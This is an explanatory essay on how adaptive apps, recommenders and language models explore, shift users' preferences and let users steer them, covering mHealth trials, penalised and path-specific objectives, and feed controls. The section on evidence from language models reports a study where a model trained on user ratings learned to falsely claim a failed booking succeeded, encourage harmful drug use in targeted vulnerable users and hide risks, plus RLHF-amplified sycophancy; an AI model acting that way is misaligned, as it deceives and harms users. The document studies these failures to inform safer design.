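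In the first HeartSteps trial, an app could send each of 44 adults a suggestion up to five times a day for six weeks, at times they chose. At each of these times, it sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to break up sitting with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that a suggestion added 35 steps to the next half hour, a 14% increase that was not quite statistically significant. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, and suggestions about sitting had no detectable effect. A suggestion added 167 steps at the start of the trial, but the effect faded. Some of the extra steps may have come from walks that people would otherwise have taken later in the day.

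In the next version, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, an algorithm adjusted the chance of sending a suggestion. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) kept this chance between 0.1 and 0.8, partly so that researchers could analyse the data afterwards. Such analysis requires that both sending and not sending were possible each time, and it becomes unreliable when a few very unlikely actions carry huge weights. The limits were also meant to keep the algorithm learning if people's responses changed.

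The table shows how many suggestions these limits imply for someone who is always available.

| Trial | Chances to send one | Probability of sending | Expected number per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First HeartSteps trial | 5 a day for 6 weeks | 0.6 | 126 |
| Personalised HeartSteps | 5 a day for 90 days | 0.1 to 0.8 | 45 to 360 |
| ADAPT | 12 a week for 36 weeks | 0.5 in the first week, then 0.1 to 0.9 | 48 to 384 |

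The upper limit protects people from constant prompting, but the lower limit forces the app to keep experimenting. In personalised HeartSteps, someone for whom suggestions never work can still expect to receive about 45. ADAPT's participants can temporarily switch suggestions off, which overrides the lower limit.

Liao and colleagues also had the algorithm track burden with a quantity they called dosage. At each of the five daily decision times, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision time. A suggestion therefore loses half its weight in just under three days. The algorithm favours sending a suggestion only if the expected benefit in the next half hour outweighs the harm to later responses, which it estimates using the dosage. This is close to the stopping rule above, except that the 0.1 minimum still applies.

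Trials may not need so much exploration. Li and colleagues tested their method on data from two micro-randomised trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. They found that raising the minimum probability increases regret, but that a trial can explore less and still have enough statistical power to detect average effects. Their theory also indicates that the trade-off improves with more participants, since each person then supplies less of the evidence.

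A trial can stay within its limits and still learn little. To check whether Oralytics had learned anything real, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in a given situation. The algorithm had apparently learned that prompts work in the evening for people who have been brushing badly, have had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. The simulations rarely produced this pattern by chance, but they easily reproduced another apparent finding, about morning prompts for poor brushers who had recently had many prompts.

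It is less clear how burdensome people found these prompts. In PEARL, 13.5% of the people who got no prompts withdrew, slightly more than in the groups that got one a day, so the prompts don't seem to have driven people away. Among exit survey respondents, 74% of the random group would have recommended the prompts to friends or family, but so would 49% of the control group, who had never received any, so this survey is a poor measure of burden.

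### Who bears the cost

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) raised the ethical questions about such systems, including who has to take part so that others can benefit. Companies were already trying out automated experiments on a massive scale at the time. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

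Oralytics shows how early users can get a less-informed system than later ones without anyone intending it. The team recruited about five people every two weeks, and everyone stayed for 70 days. The first participants got prompts based mostly on the designers' initial estimates, while the last ones joined after the model had learned from dozens of others. The participants had at least agreed to be in a study, which the early users of an ordinary app usually haven't.

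Giving every user the same number of trials does not benefit all users equally. If 100 of the walking app's 1,000 users respond better to A, that minority supplies only a tenth of the data, and the pooled result favours the option that suits the majority. To establish what suits the minority, the app needs 186 trials among those 100 people, or almost two each. The majority needs the same total, or about one trial for every five people. Serving both groups equally well therefore takes nine times as many trials per person in the minority as in the majority.

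That inequality seems acceptable if the extra trials lead to better prompts for the people who undergo them. It would be hard to defend if the company chose a small group to test on because its members complain less, and then used the results for everyone. Raghavan and colleagues also show that one group's presence can worsen a system's performance for another, but that this harm almost disappears under a greedy algorithm if the data are varied enough. That finding would not help the walking app's minority unless the app could tell them apart from other users.

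### What the limits leave out

These limits all count trials, prompts or lost benefit, none of which measures harm to autonomy. A walking app that tests two honest messages 93 times each scores much worse on these measures than one that secretly tests five times whether its user buys more coaching when she is feeling low. A conservative bandit can even favour the message that is worse for autonomy. Suppose message B gets her out walking 70% of the time by making her feel guilty. Against a minimum of 0.45, each morning with B adds 0.25 to the budget, five times as much as a morning with A, so the guarantee never limits the use of B.

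Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a theoretical model of a physiotherapy app that measures benefit by whether the user does her exercises, scoring 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. The app can make the exercises feel easier or make quitting less appealing, for instance with a streak of active days that she would lose. When she is far from recovery, the app's best policy is to use either method, and its score doesn't favour helping her over trapping her.

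A count of prompts also doesn't show their content. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the messages in Oralytics drew on curiosity and on reciprocity, people's tendency to return a favour. That may be harmless when the aim is cleaner teeth, but the count would be the same if the messages exploited users' sense of debt.

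Designers can try to measure other effects besides the behaviour they want to encourage. ADAPT estimates how useful each participant finds the app, separately from its benefit, so that the algorithm can account for suggestions that irritate people and put them off later. The estimate uses ratings of usefulness, completed surveys, how often people open pages in the app and whether they wear their tracker. This should detect annoyance, but someone who checked the app compulsively would look like a satisfied user.

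An outsider can check a numerical limit from the log, for example whether an app explored on more than 5% of days, whereas there is no agreed measure of autonomy. Numerical limits work best once the unacceptable options have been removed. PEARL did something similar by drawing every prompt from a fixed library. Behavioural scientists wrote about 20 messages for each theme and checked about 10 more written by a language model.

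Lee and colleagues suggest that AI could write prompts for each user. If it did so every day, every message would be untested and no one could review them all beforehand. A limit on the number of trials would then mean little, and the designers would have to decide which kinds of appeal the AI may use and check samples of what it sends.

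## Limiting how far a system shifts its users' preferences

Designers have to directly limit how far a system shifts its users' preferences, especially when training rewards the system for shifting them. Capping the number of trials doesn't prevent these shifts, because a system can cause them without experimenting. The film service that replaced most of a viewer's tastes by repeating one film had already stopped its trials.

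### Why changing people can pay

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning. Their designers define a reward, such as 1 for every click, and the system searches for the policy that earns the most reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. If the system's actions affect how easy a user is to please later, a policy that changes her preferences can earn more reward than one that satisfies the preferences she already has.

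Carroll and colleagues show this with a 2024 example in which a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. Bob initially rates the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. After one exposure he rates further content at 100. Over two steps, showing him the content both times earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, converting Bob therefore gives the highest total, although he objected at the start.

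Over a long enough horizon, even a tiny gain per step outweighs the initial loss. Suppose the conversion were permanent and Bob then rated the content at only 11. The first exposure would lose 110 (−100 instead of 10) and each later step would gain 1, so converting him would increase total reward if more than 110 steps followed. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that can move a person irreversibly from one state to another. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the system can achieve without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

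Designers can remove this incentive by shortening the horizon, but that may create an incentive to show clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now and reduces trust in the service later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will show it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a horizon long enough to include the lost trust may also be long enough to reward habit-forming content.

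### Evidence from language models

These calculations show which policy would earn the most, but a real system may never find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models find such policies when they learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, and the team then trained it on those users' ratings.

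Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them.

Most real people wouldn't reward such advice, so the team also tried a population in which only 2% of users did. The model personalised its advice in the ordinary sense, learning to recognise these users from their background information and encouraging only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

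Two attempts to prevent the harm worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, instead of lying to users, the trained model talked them out of booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather.

In most of these results, the model exploits people's existing weaknesses rather than changing their preferences to earn a later reward. The setting closest to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to do something like try smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and more users went ahead. But Williams and colleagues tested no real users, and they call this set-up unrealistic. Its conversations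 also lasted only one or two steps. When they trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

More recent work has studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why training on human preferences can strengthen it. If raters favour answers that accept their premises, the reward model, which stands in for the raters during training, learns to reward agreement, and further training amplifies it. Across a range of models and datasets, the size of this bias in the reward predicted the direction in which a model's behaviour would drift.

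*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to serve users' long-term well-being. It notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering, and cites reports of assistants that kept affirming users' delusions. These reports can't show how those users would have fared without an assistant, but they suggest that reinforcing people's existing beliefs may do as much harm as persuading them of new ones.

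### A recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a simulation to test whether designers could predict preference shifts before releasing a recommender, and train it to avoid them. They represented a user's taste as a direction on a circle. At each of ten steps the recommender offered a selection of items, and the user picked item x with a probability proportional to

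(share of x in the selection) × e^(β x·u)

Here u is her current taste, x·u measures how well the item matches it, and β measures how predictably she picks good matches. Her taste then moved towards whatever would be convenient to like, given what she expected the recommender to offer, though her existing taste limited the change.

The team designed this world to reward manipulation. All the users began with tastes near 130°, and β varied around the circle, from 1 at 80° to 4 at 270°. Predictable users pick better matches and so engage more, which gives a long-horizon recommender an incentive to shift users' tastes to where they are predictable. Because the team built in this incentive, the experiment can't show how common such incentives are in real services.

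**The learned user model.** A real company can't observe u. The team therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 logged sequences of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had picked. From a user's history, the network estimates how likely each possible taste is at the next step. The team then combined these estimates with the choice rule above:

P(next choice) = Σ P(next choice, given taste u and the selection) × P(taste u, given the history)

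where the sum runs over all possible tastes. Training adjusted the network until its predicted choices matched the logged ones. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the team had it offer a selection, drew a choice from the model, added both to the history and repeated the process. The model inferred users' next preferences about as well as a method that knew exactly how those preferences changed. It had the advantage of a log from several different policies, which makes a lack of overlap less likely.

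**The penalised objective.** Let r(uₜ) be how well the chosen item matches the user's current taste, which is the simulation's measure of engagement. Let r(u₀) be how well it matches her taste at the start, and r(u_rand) how well it matches the taste she would have developed under random recommendations. The gaps r(uₜ) − r(u₀) and r(uₜ) − r(u_rand) grow as the recommender moves her away from these two baselines. Subtracting a third of each gap from engagement gives

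r(uₜ) − ⅓[r(uₜ) − r(u₀)] − ⅓[r(uₜ) − r(u_rand)] = ⅓[r(uₜ) + r(u₀) + r(u_rand)]

So penalising both shifts is the same as maximising the sum of the three scores, which is how the team trained the penalised recommenders.

The table gives total scores over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs and calculated from the users' true tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial taste | Value by random-feed taste | Sum |
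|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, trained on the learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalty, trained on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

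Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement (7.49), but its recommendations had a value of −0.08 when measured by users' initial tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, to 5.28, and raised that value to 6.21.

The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less meaningful than its size suggests, because the sum includes the two penalty terms and a system trained to maximise it should score well on it. The same is partly true of the value by initial taste. The loss of engagement is more informative, since it shows what was given up to protect users' preferences. The penalised recommender's items also suited users' original tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it was partly serving people as they used to be.

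The first four recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which in real life would mean experimenting on people. The last two trained only on the learned model, and the penalty still worked, with engagement falling from 6.40 to 5.48. The model's estimates of how bad a recommender was were less reliable. It valued the unpenalised long-horizon recommender at 1.28 by initial taste (the true figure was −0.08) and at 2.05 by random-feed taste (the true figure was −1.09). It still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones. A company could therefore use such a model to choose the safer of two feeds, but it would be risky to rely on it to decide whether either was safe enough.

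Real users would be harder to model. The method depends on knowing the rule people use to choose. A company can check predicted choices against real ones, but it has no record of users' true preferences to compare with the inferred ones.

### Eight objectives for people who change

The penalised recommender gives equal weight to a user's current taste, her initial taste and a hypothetical one, mainly in case any of them is the wrong standard. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives that each specify whose preferences should count. In the table, R(t; θ) is the rating the person would give step t if she were in state θ. Her actual state at step t is θₜ, and her final state is θ_H. E is an average over chance, sums run over all steps, and "noop" marks what would happen if the system did nothing. The last column assumes Bob starts out disliking conspiracy content and the horizon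 is longer than two steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[Σ R(t; θₜ)] | Rewards making people easier to please | Converts him |
| Final reward | E[Σ R(t; θ_H)] | Ignores objections from earlier selves | Converts him |
| Initial reward | E[Σ R(t; θ₀)] | Locks in the starting preferences | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | E[Σₜ Σ_θ P_noop(θₜ = θ) × R(t; θ)] | Can't value improvements on how she would have developed anyway | Leaves him alone |
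| Constrained real-time reward | E[Σ R(t; θₜ)], provided that her states are as likely as under noop | Often permits only inaction | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | E[R(t; θₜ)], separately at each step | Overlooks later costs | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | E[Σ R(t; θ_chosen)] | Someone must choose the right state | Depends on the state chosen |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every possible self must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and no worse for the rest | Often permits only inaction | Leaves him alone |

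Recommenders trained on long-run engagement roughly follow the real-time objective. Training a language model on people's judgements of finished answers is closer to the final-reward objective. That objective favours converting Bob even over a single step, because it counts only his opinion afterwards, when he is pleased with the change.

Several objectives that protect Bob fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt one such case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because that is what he originally wanted. Natural shifts gives the same result, since without the assistant he would still have wanted to be a poet. In another example, both objectives reward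 endless clickbait because they score each headline by the preferences of a reader who is not yet disillusioned.

ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency plus unambiguous desirability. Its central condition is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every state θ the person could reach

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total value of policy π as she would rate it in state θ. Derek and Bob are both safe under this rule, but it usually leaves the system with little to do. Over three steps, Bob as he is now rates inaction at 30, and every exposure to conspiracy content lowers his rating by 110. He therefore rejects any policy that includes even one exposure. As a conspiracy theorist he would rate inaction at −300 and welcome every exposure, but his approval can't override the earlier objection. Only inaction passes.

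Under this condition, a system may act only if every self it could produce in the user would approve, even those it would never produce. A more persuasive system can produce more selves, so more of them must approve. A walking app could warn its user about a storm, for example, if she would want the warning whether she felt lazy or energetic. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction passes by definition, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real situations, including ones where people need help.

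### Removing the reward for influence

Designers can also leave influence unrestricted but stop rewarding the system for it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes first identifying the "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Designers then train the system on the benefits of its actions, except those that arise through changes in the delicate parts.

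Write U(a, Z) for the total reward when the system takes action a and the delicate part, here the user's preferences, develops as Z. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is how her preferences develop after action a. A path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z_default)

where Z_default is how they would have developed after some default action. If the default is to do nothing, Bob's rating of conspiracy content stays at −100 in every calculation, and no horizon is long enough to make converting him pay.

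Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A path-specific robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing, and so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short way. A recommender built like this wouldn't convert Bob on purpose, but if he became a conspiracy theorist as a side effect of something else, it would then serve him conspiracy content.

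The calculation requires a comparison with a case that nobody can observe, in which the system takes one action while the user's preferences develop as if it had taken another. Experiments cannot measure this without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. Designers have to simulate the default policy, assume a rule for how preferences normally develop, or treat preferences as fixed.

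Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who clicked became more active. Copies of the best-scoring recommenders regularly replaced the worst. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because accurate recommendations repeated the topics each user already liked. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. Recommending articles at random also caused some drift.

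The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that it comes to little harm unless something deliberately tries to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. The trial on X gives this mixed support, because the ranked feed changed opinions on current events but not party loyalty.

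Leaving preference changes out of the calculation also leaves out any harm they do. If misleading headlines make a user trust a service less, and its designers class her trust as delicate, the loss of trust no longer counts against the headlines. Carroll and colleagues treat path-specific objectives as similar to the natural shifts objective, under which the system recommended clickbait.

### A budget for influence

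Kanwal and Tran would limit the size of the shift, whatever causes it. They compare the policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and measure the gap between the user's expected preferences at each time t:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is a budget for the cumulative divergence over the whole period, and δ_max is a limit at any one time.

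Suppose that, without a walking app, a user would stay at 0.4 on a scale of how much she likes walking, but the app raises this by 0.05 a week until it reaches 0.6. The gap is 0.05 in the first week, 0.10 in the second, 0.15 in the third and 0.20 in every week after that. With the budget B set to 5, the sum of these gaps exceeds it in week 27, although her preferences stopped changing in week 4. Because the sum counts every week in which she differs from the baseline, a lasting change eventually exhausts any fixed budget, and an app that had to obey the rule indefinitely would have to bring her liking for walking back towards 0.4.

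Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the user is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the previous step. If δ_max is 0.1, the limit allows the app to move her 0.1 from the baseline overnight but not 0.15 over three weeks. Limiting how much Δ(t) changes from one step to the next would match their intention better.

The formula also compares averages, so it can miss polarisation. If a feed pushes half of a group towards one extreme and half towards the other, the average may not move. To detect this, designers would have to apply the limit to each person separately, or compare whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence does.

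Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave the budget, the distance measure and the baseline open, and whoever sets these decides how strict the rule is. A company that set its own budget could choose a scale on which its product's effects look small. A regulator would be more independent but would have no obvious number to start from, because preferences have no natural unit. The regulator could instead require that a new version of a feed move users' preferences no further from those of a randomly assigned comparison group than the old version did. This would stop the influence from growing but would accept whatever influence the old version had.

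A single budget also treats all preferences alike. Shifting a user by 0.2 towards enjoying walks would count the same as shifting her views on immigration by 0.2. Separate limits would make more sense, with a very low limit for political opinions in a system that has no legitimate reason to change them.

### When change is the purpose

Tutoring and therapy are hard cases for all these methods because part of their purpose is to change a pupil's interests or a client's fears. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while tired, but it gives her energy, and she then rates further nudges at 100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so no formula can protect Bob from conspiracy theories without also stopping the trainer from nudging Diana.

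One could reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to overrule her when she was tired, whereas Bob asked for nothing of the kind. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas can't directly express what a person thinks about being influenced, and that adding this might help to capture autonomy. But they doubt that designers could record everything that matters in practice. A universal formula is therefore unlikely, but the designers of a tutoring or therapy service need to know only which changes their own users came for.

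Freezing preferences is especially unsuitable for therapy. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose chatbot learns what he values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises his initial ratings would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Maximising his ratings as he gives them isn't safe either, as Williams and colleagues showed with a therapy chatbot they trained.

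For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of inaction. An AI tutor would then use none of its budget by making a pupil as keen on mathematics as a human tutor would. But human tutors vary, and if the AI inspired her more than a person could, the rule would count that as excess influence. Distance from the baseline also doesn't measure the direction of a change. A chatbot that helps a client overcome a fear of flying could move him as far as one that makes him dependent on it.

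A better approach would be to let the system make the change the person came for and protect everything else. Path-specific objectives could do this, since designers choose what to class as delicate. They could reward a therapy chatbot for reducing a client's fear of flying, but not for anything it gained by changing his politics or his attachment to the chatbot. They would therefore have to protect users' loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues' simulation left unprotected because a news service may fairly earn it by being good. In therapy, a client's growing need to come back may be a sign that the treatment is failing.

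## Letting users decide what is learned and tried

A therapy service can ask a client what changes he wants from therapy. The makers of a walking app can likewise ask a user, instead of testing prompts on her for months without her knowledge. Her answer may slightly change how much she walks, but she at least knows what they are trying to learn and can refuse to answer.

One answer from a user can replace many trials. Suppose again that prompt B suits nine users in ten and prompt A suits the rest, who all have bad knees. The prompt that suits a user succeeds at a rate of 0.7, and the other at 0.5. The app sends everyone B. Asking a user about her knees has a one in ten chance of revealing that she should get A, which would gain her 0.2 walks a day. Over 300 days, the question therefore adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 300 = 6 walks on average. Learning the same thing from her behaviour would take about 186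 mornings.

But the question is useful only if the app already has evidence that knees matter, probably from trials on other people. The user herself may not know which prompt would work, and in PEARL people's survey answers were a poor guide.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Every question costs the user some effort, so a system has to choose. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, propose a method for web agents, which are programs that book travel, shop and schedule meetings for someone. They value learning a missing preference m as

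V(m) = E[ΔU₁(m) + ΔU₂(m) + …] − λ × effort − β × disclosure risk

Here ΔUₖ(m) is how much better the agent would do future task k if it knew m, and E averages over the tasks that may come up. Disclosure risk depends on how sensitive the answer is. The weights λ and β set how much the two penalties count, and were 0.5 and 0.25 in the tests.

In many earlier methods, an agent asks a question only if the answer helps enough with the current task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a traveller's seat preference. Asking carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers one booking at a time would lose 0.10 by asking, so it never asks. Over four bookings, the answer is worth 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

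The agent estimates these values by working through three sample tasks of each kind and comparing the choices it would make with and without each possible answer. It multiplies the average improvement by the number of such tasks it expects, then subtracts the drawbacks of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value per unit of effort, then recalculates, because one answer can make another question pointless. It stops when no remaining question has a positive net value, or when it has used up the effort allowed for that conversation.

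The team tested the method on 180 simulated users, each with 27 characteristics, about half of which the agent didn't know at the start. Each user gave the agent ten tasks, scored from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | Questions per user | Total task score | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Ask whatever a language model considers most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
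| Ask if the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Ask if future tasks justify it | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Perfect foresight | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

The clearest result is that asking too much is worse than not asking at all. The advantage of counting future tasks is small, at 0.09, and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It also depends on λ, the weight given to effort. If the agents asked the same questions but λ were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two strategies would score about the same.

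Considering future tasks helped more over longer periods. With 20 tasks per user, 34% of the preferences worth learning were worthwhile only if used repeatedly. The agent that considered only the current task learned 5% of these, while the new method learned 80%. Among the 120 users with at least one such preference, the new method scored 0.26 higher after costs, a statistically significant difference.

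However, the strategy with perfect foresight learned only 45% of those preferences, so the new method was asking too many questions. In the main test, 39% of its questions brought no benefit. The agent's forecasts of future tasks didn't help either, since it did just as well when it assumed every kind of task was equally likely.

The simulated users never got tired of being asked, and any answers they gave were accurate. Wang and colleagues warn that companies could misuse such an agent to collect more personal data than the agent needs. They recommend that it ask only with the user's consent and let her see, edit and delete what it has stored.

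### Controls over a feed

Most feeds give users little chance to say what they want, but some ways to object. Meta's *User Control* lists buttons for marking a recommended post "interested" or "not interested", hiding a post, and blocking chosen words. These are reactions to single posts, and the system has to infer what each one means. Someone who hides a video about a flood may dislike that video, that channel or all news about disasters.

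Newer controls let people correct the user model directly. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows a user the topics it has inferred from her activity and lets her change the list. According to Social Media Today, Instagram began testing it for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025 and later extended it to the Explore page and the main feed. On Threads, another Meta app, people can write a public request to the algorithm, and PPC Land reports that the request lasts for three days. MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reports that Facebook began inviting users to direct their Feed and Reels with written prompts in October 2026.

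The Facebook controls can change recommendations within the same session, but Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals. Trattner (2026) asks in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. He imagines someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but her feed keeps showing articles about the illness. If she tells it to stop and then opens one related article, a system that treats her instruction as one more signal may start showing them again.

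Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last as long as the user was told it would, unless she changes it herself. A softer request to "show less" could remain open to revision. He also wants platforms to explain what will replace the missing content, since a feed without disaster videos will show something else instead.

A full reset is less selective, removing everything useful the system has learned along with mistakes and passing interests. Instagram's reset clears the recommendations, but the app then starts personalising them again from what the user does. Because a reset makes the system treat the user as new, it may also lead to more exploration.

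### How an instruction reaches the feed

A list of topics is useful only if it affects what the recommender shows. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta built to connect the two. A language model reads a user's recent activity and suggests interests in ordinary words. The system keeps an inferred interest only if at least three of the user's past actions support it. She can remove entries or add her own, and later inferences can't overwrite her edits.

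When 393 users checked 7,261 of the interests on their lists, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the ones they rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without any personal interest and 29% were passing interests, and a system using viewing history alone would have kept both kinds.

If a user adds painting to her list of interests, the system searches for painting videos, ranks them higher and may reserve a place for one near the top of her feed. On average, people received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, removing these steps cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The search accounted for 13.7 of those points, so a control that only reordered videos the recommender had already picked would be much weaker. Removing an interest is less effective. With a stronger filter, unwanted topics reappeared 11.8% less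 than with the previous one, so some still got through.

When an Instagram user adds painting as an interest, the system may have no data on how she responds to painting videos, so it shows her some and learns from her reactions. She therefore chooses what the system tries, whereas in the sleep-reminder campaign the platform chose the unfamiliar clips. She doesn't control what the system infers from how long she watches.

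### When people say one thing and click another

Guo and colleagues found that what people asked for differed from what held their attention. Users with at least one declared interest liked 11.55% of the videos that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But the share they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher for the matching videos, and they spent 10% less time on each.

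A feed that maximises viewing time would discount the instruction because of this, but there are other possible explanations. The system knows less about a newly declared interest, so it may pick worse videos, or the user may value painting videos without wanting to watch them to the end. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* treats what people say they want as a proxy for what they would choose after careful thought. This 2026 study of young adults also cites an argument that people without controls may engage more with eye-catching posts that don't match their stated preferences. The audit of Twitter's ranking gave similar evidence for political tweets. But what people say they want can also be misleading. For example, someone may ask for documentaries because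 she thinks she ought to watch them, but be happy with comedies after work.

A system can also misunderstand a sincere answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it, but not to responses that scored well on automatic text measures of it. So a user who asks for more creative answers probably means it, but an assistant that responds by using rarer words may not give her what she wants.

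### The effort of steering

Without a direct control, a user can steer a feed only through what she opens and ignores. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates what this requires of her. In the model, she opens items after reflection, but how long she stays depends on impulse. The feed can show her tempting or rewarding items, and it maximises viewing time.

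Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and a rewarding one for four. If she opens everything, the feed gains no time by showing her rewarding items instead. It gains time by switching only if she opens less than 40% of the tempting items, because each tempting item shown then yields less than four minutes on average.

She gets some enjoyment even from tempting items, so she loses something by refusing them. As a simplified example, suppose a tempting item is worth 1 to her and a rewarding one 2, and the feed switches to rewarding items after she has turned down five tempting ones. She gives up 5 and then gains an extra 1 on each later item, so she is better off only from the eleventh item onwards. If she plans ten items ahead or fewer, she has no reason to steer the feed, and it keeps showing her whatever holds her attention longest.

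Shirali proves that such a critical horizon exists and can be long. A user has to do more to distinguish herself if many others enjoy the tempting items. A small button that takes effort to press, and has no other benefit for her, shortens the horizon substantially. She can press it to show her lack of interest without giving up the item.

The model assumes an algorithm that responds optimally to users' strategies, and Shirali did not test it on people. But it gives a good reason for offering buttons and written instructions even if few people use them often. It also explains why "just scroll past" is poor advice for someone whose feed wastes her time.

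### Whether people want control and use it

People differ in how much control they want. In *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002) had 18 people use a conference website that recommended events. Each person tried a version that updated its recommendations automatically, one that let the user control the updating, and one that didn't adapt. Their reactions to automatic and controlled updating differed markedly, for reasons that ranged from stable personal traits to unpredictable details of the situation. The study is too small to show how common each preference is, but it counts against imposing either version on everyone.

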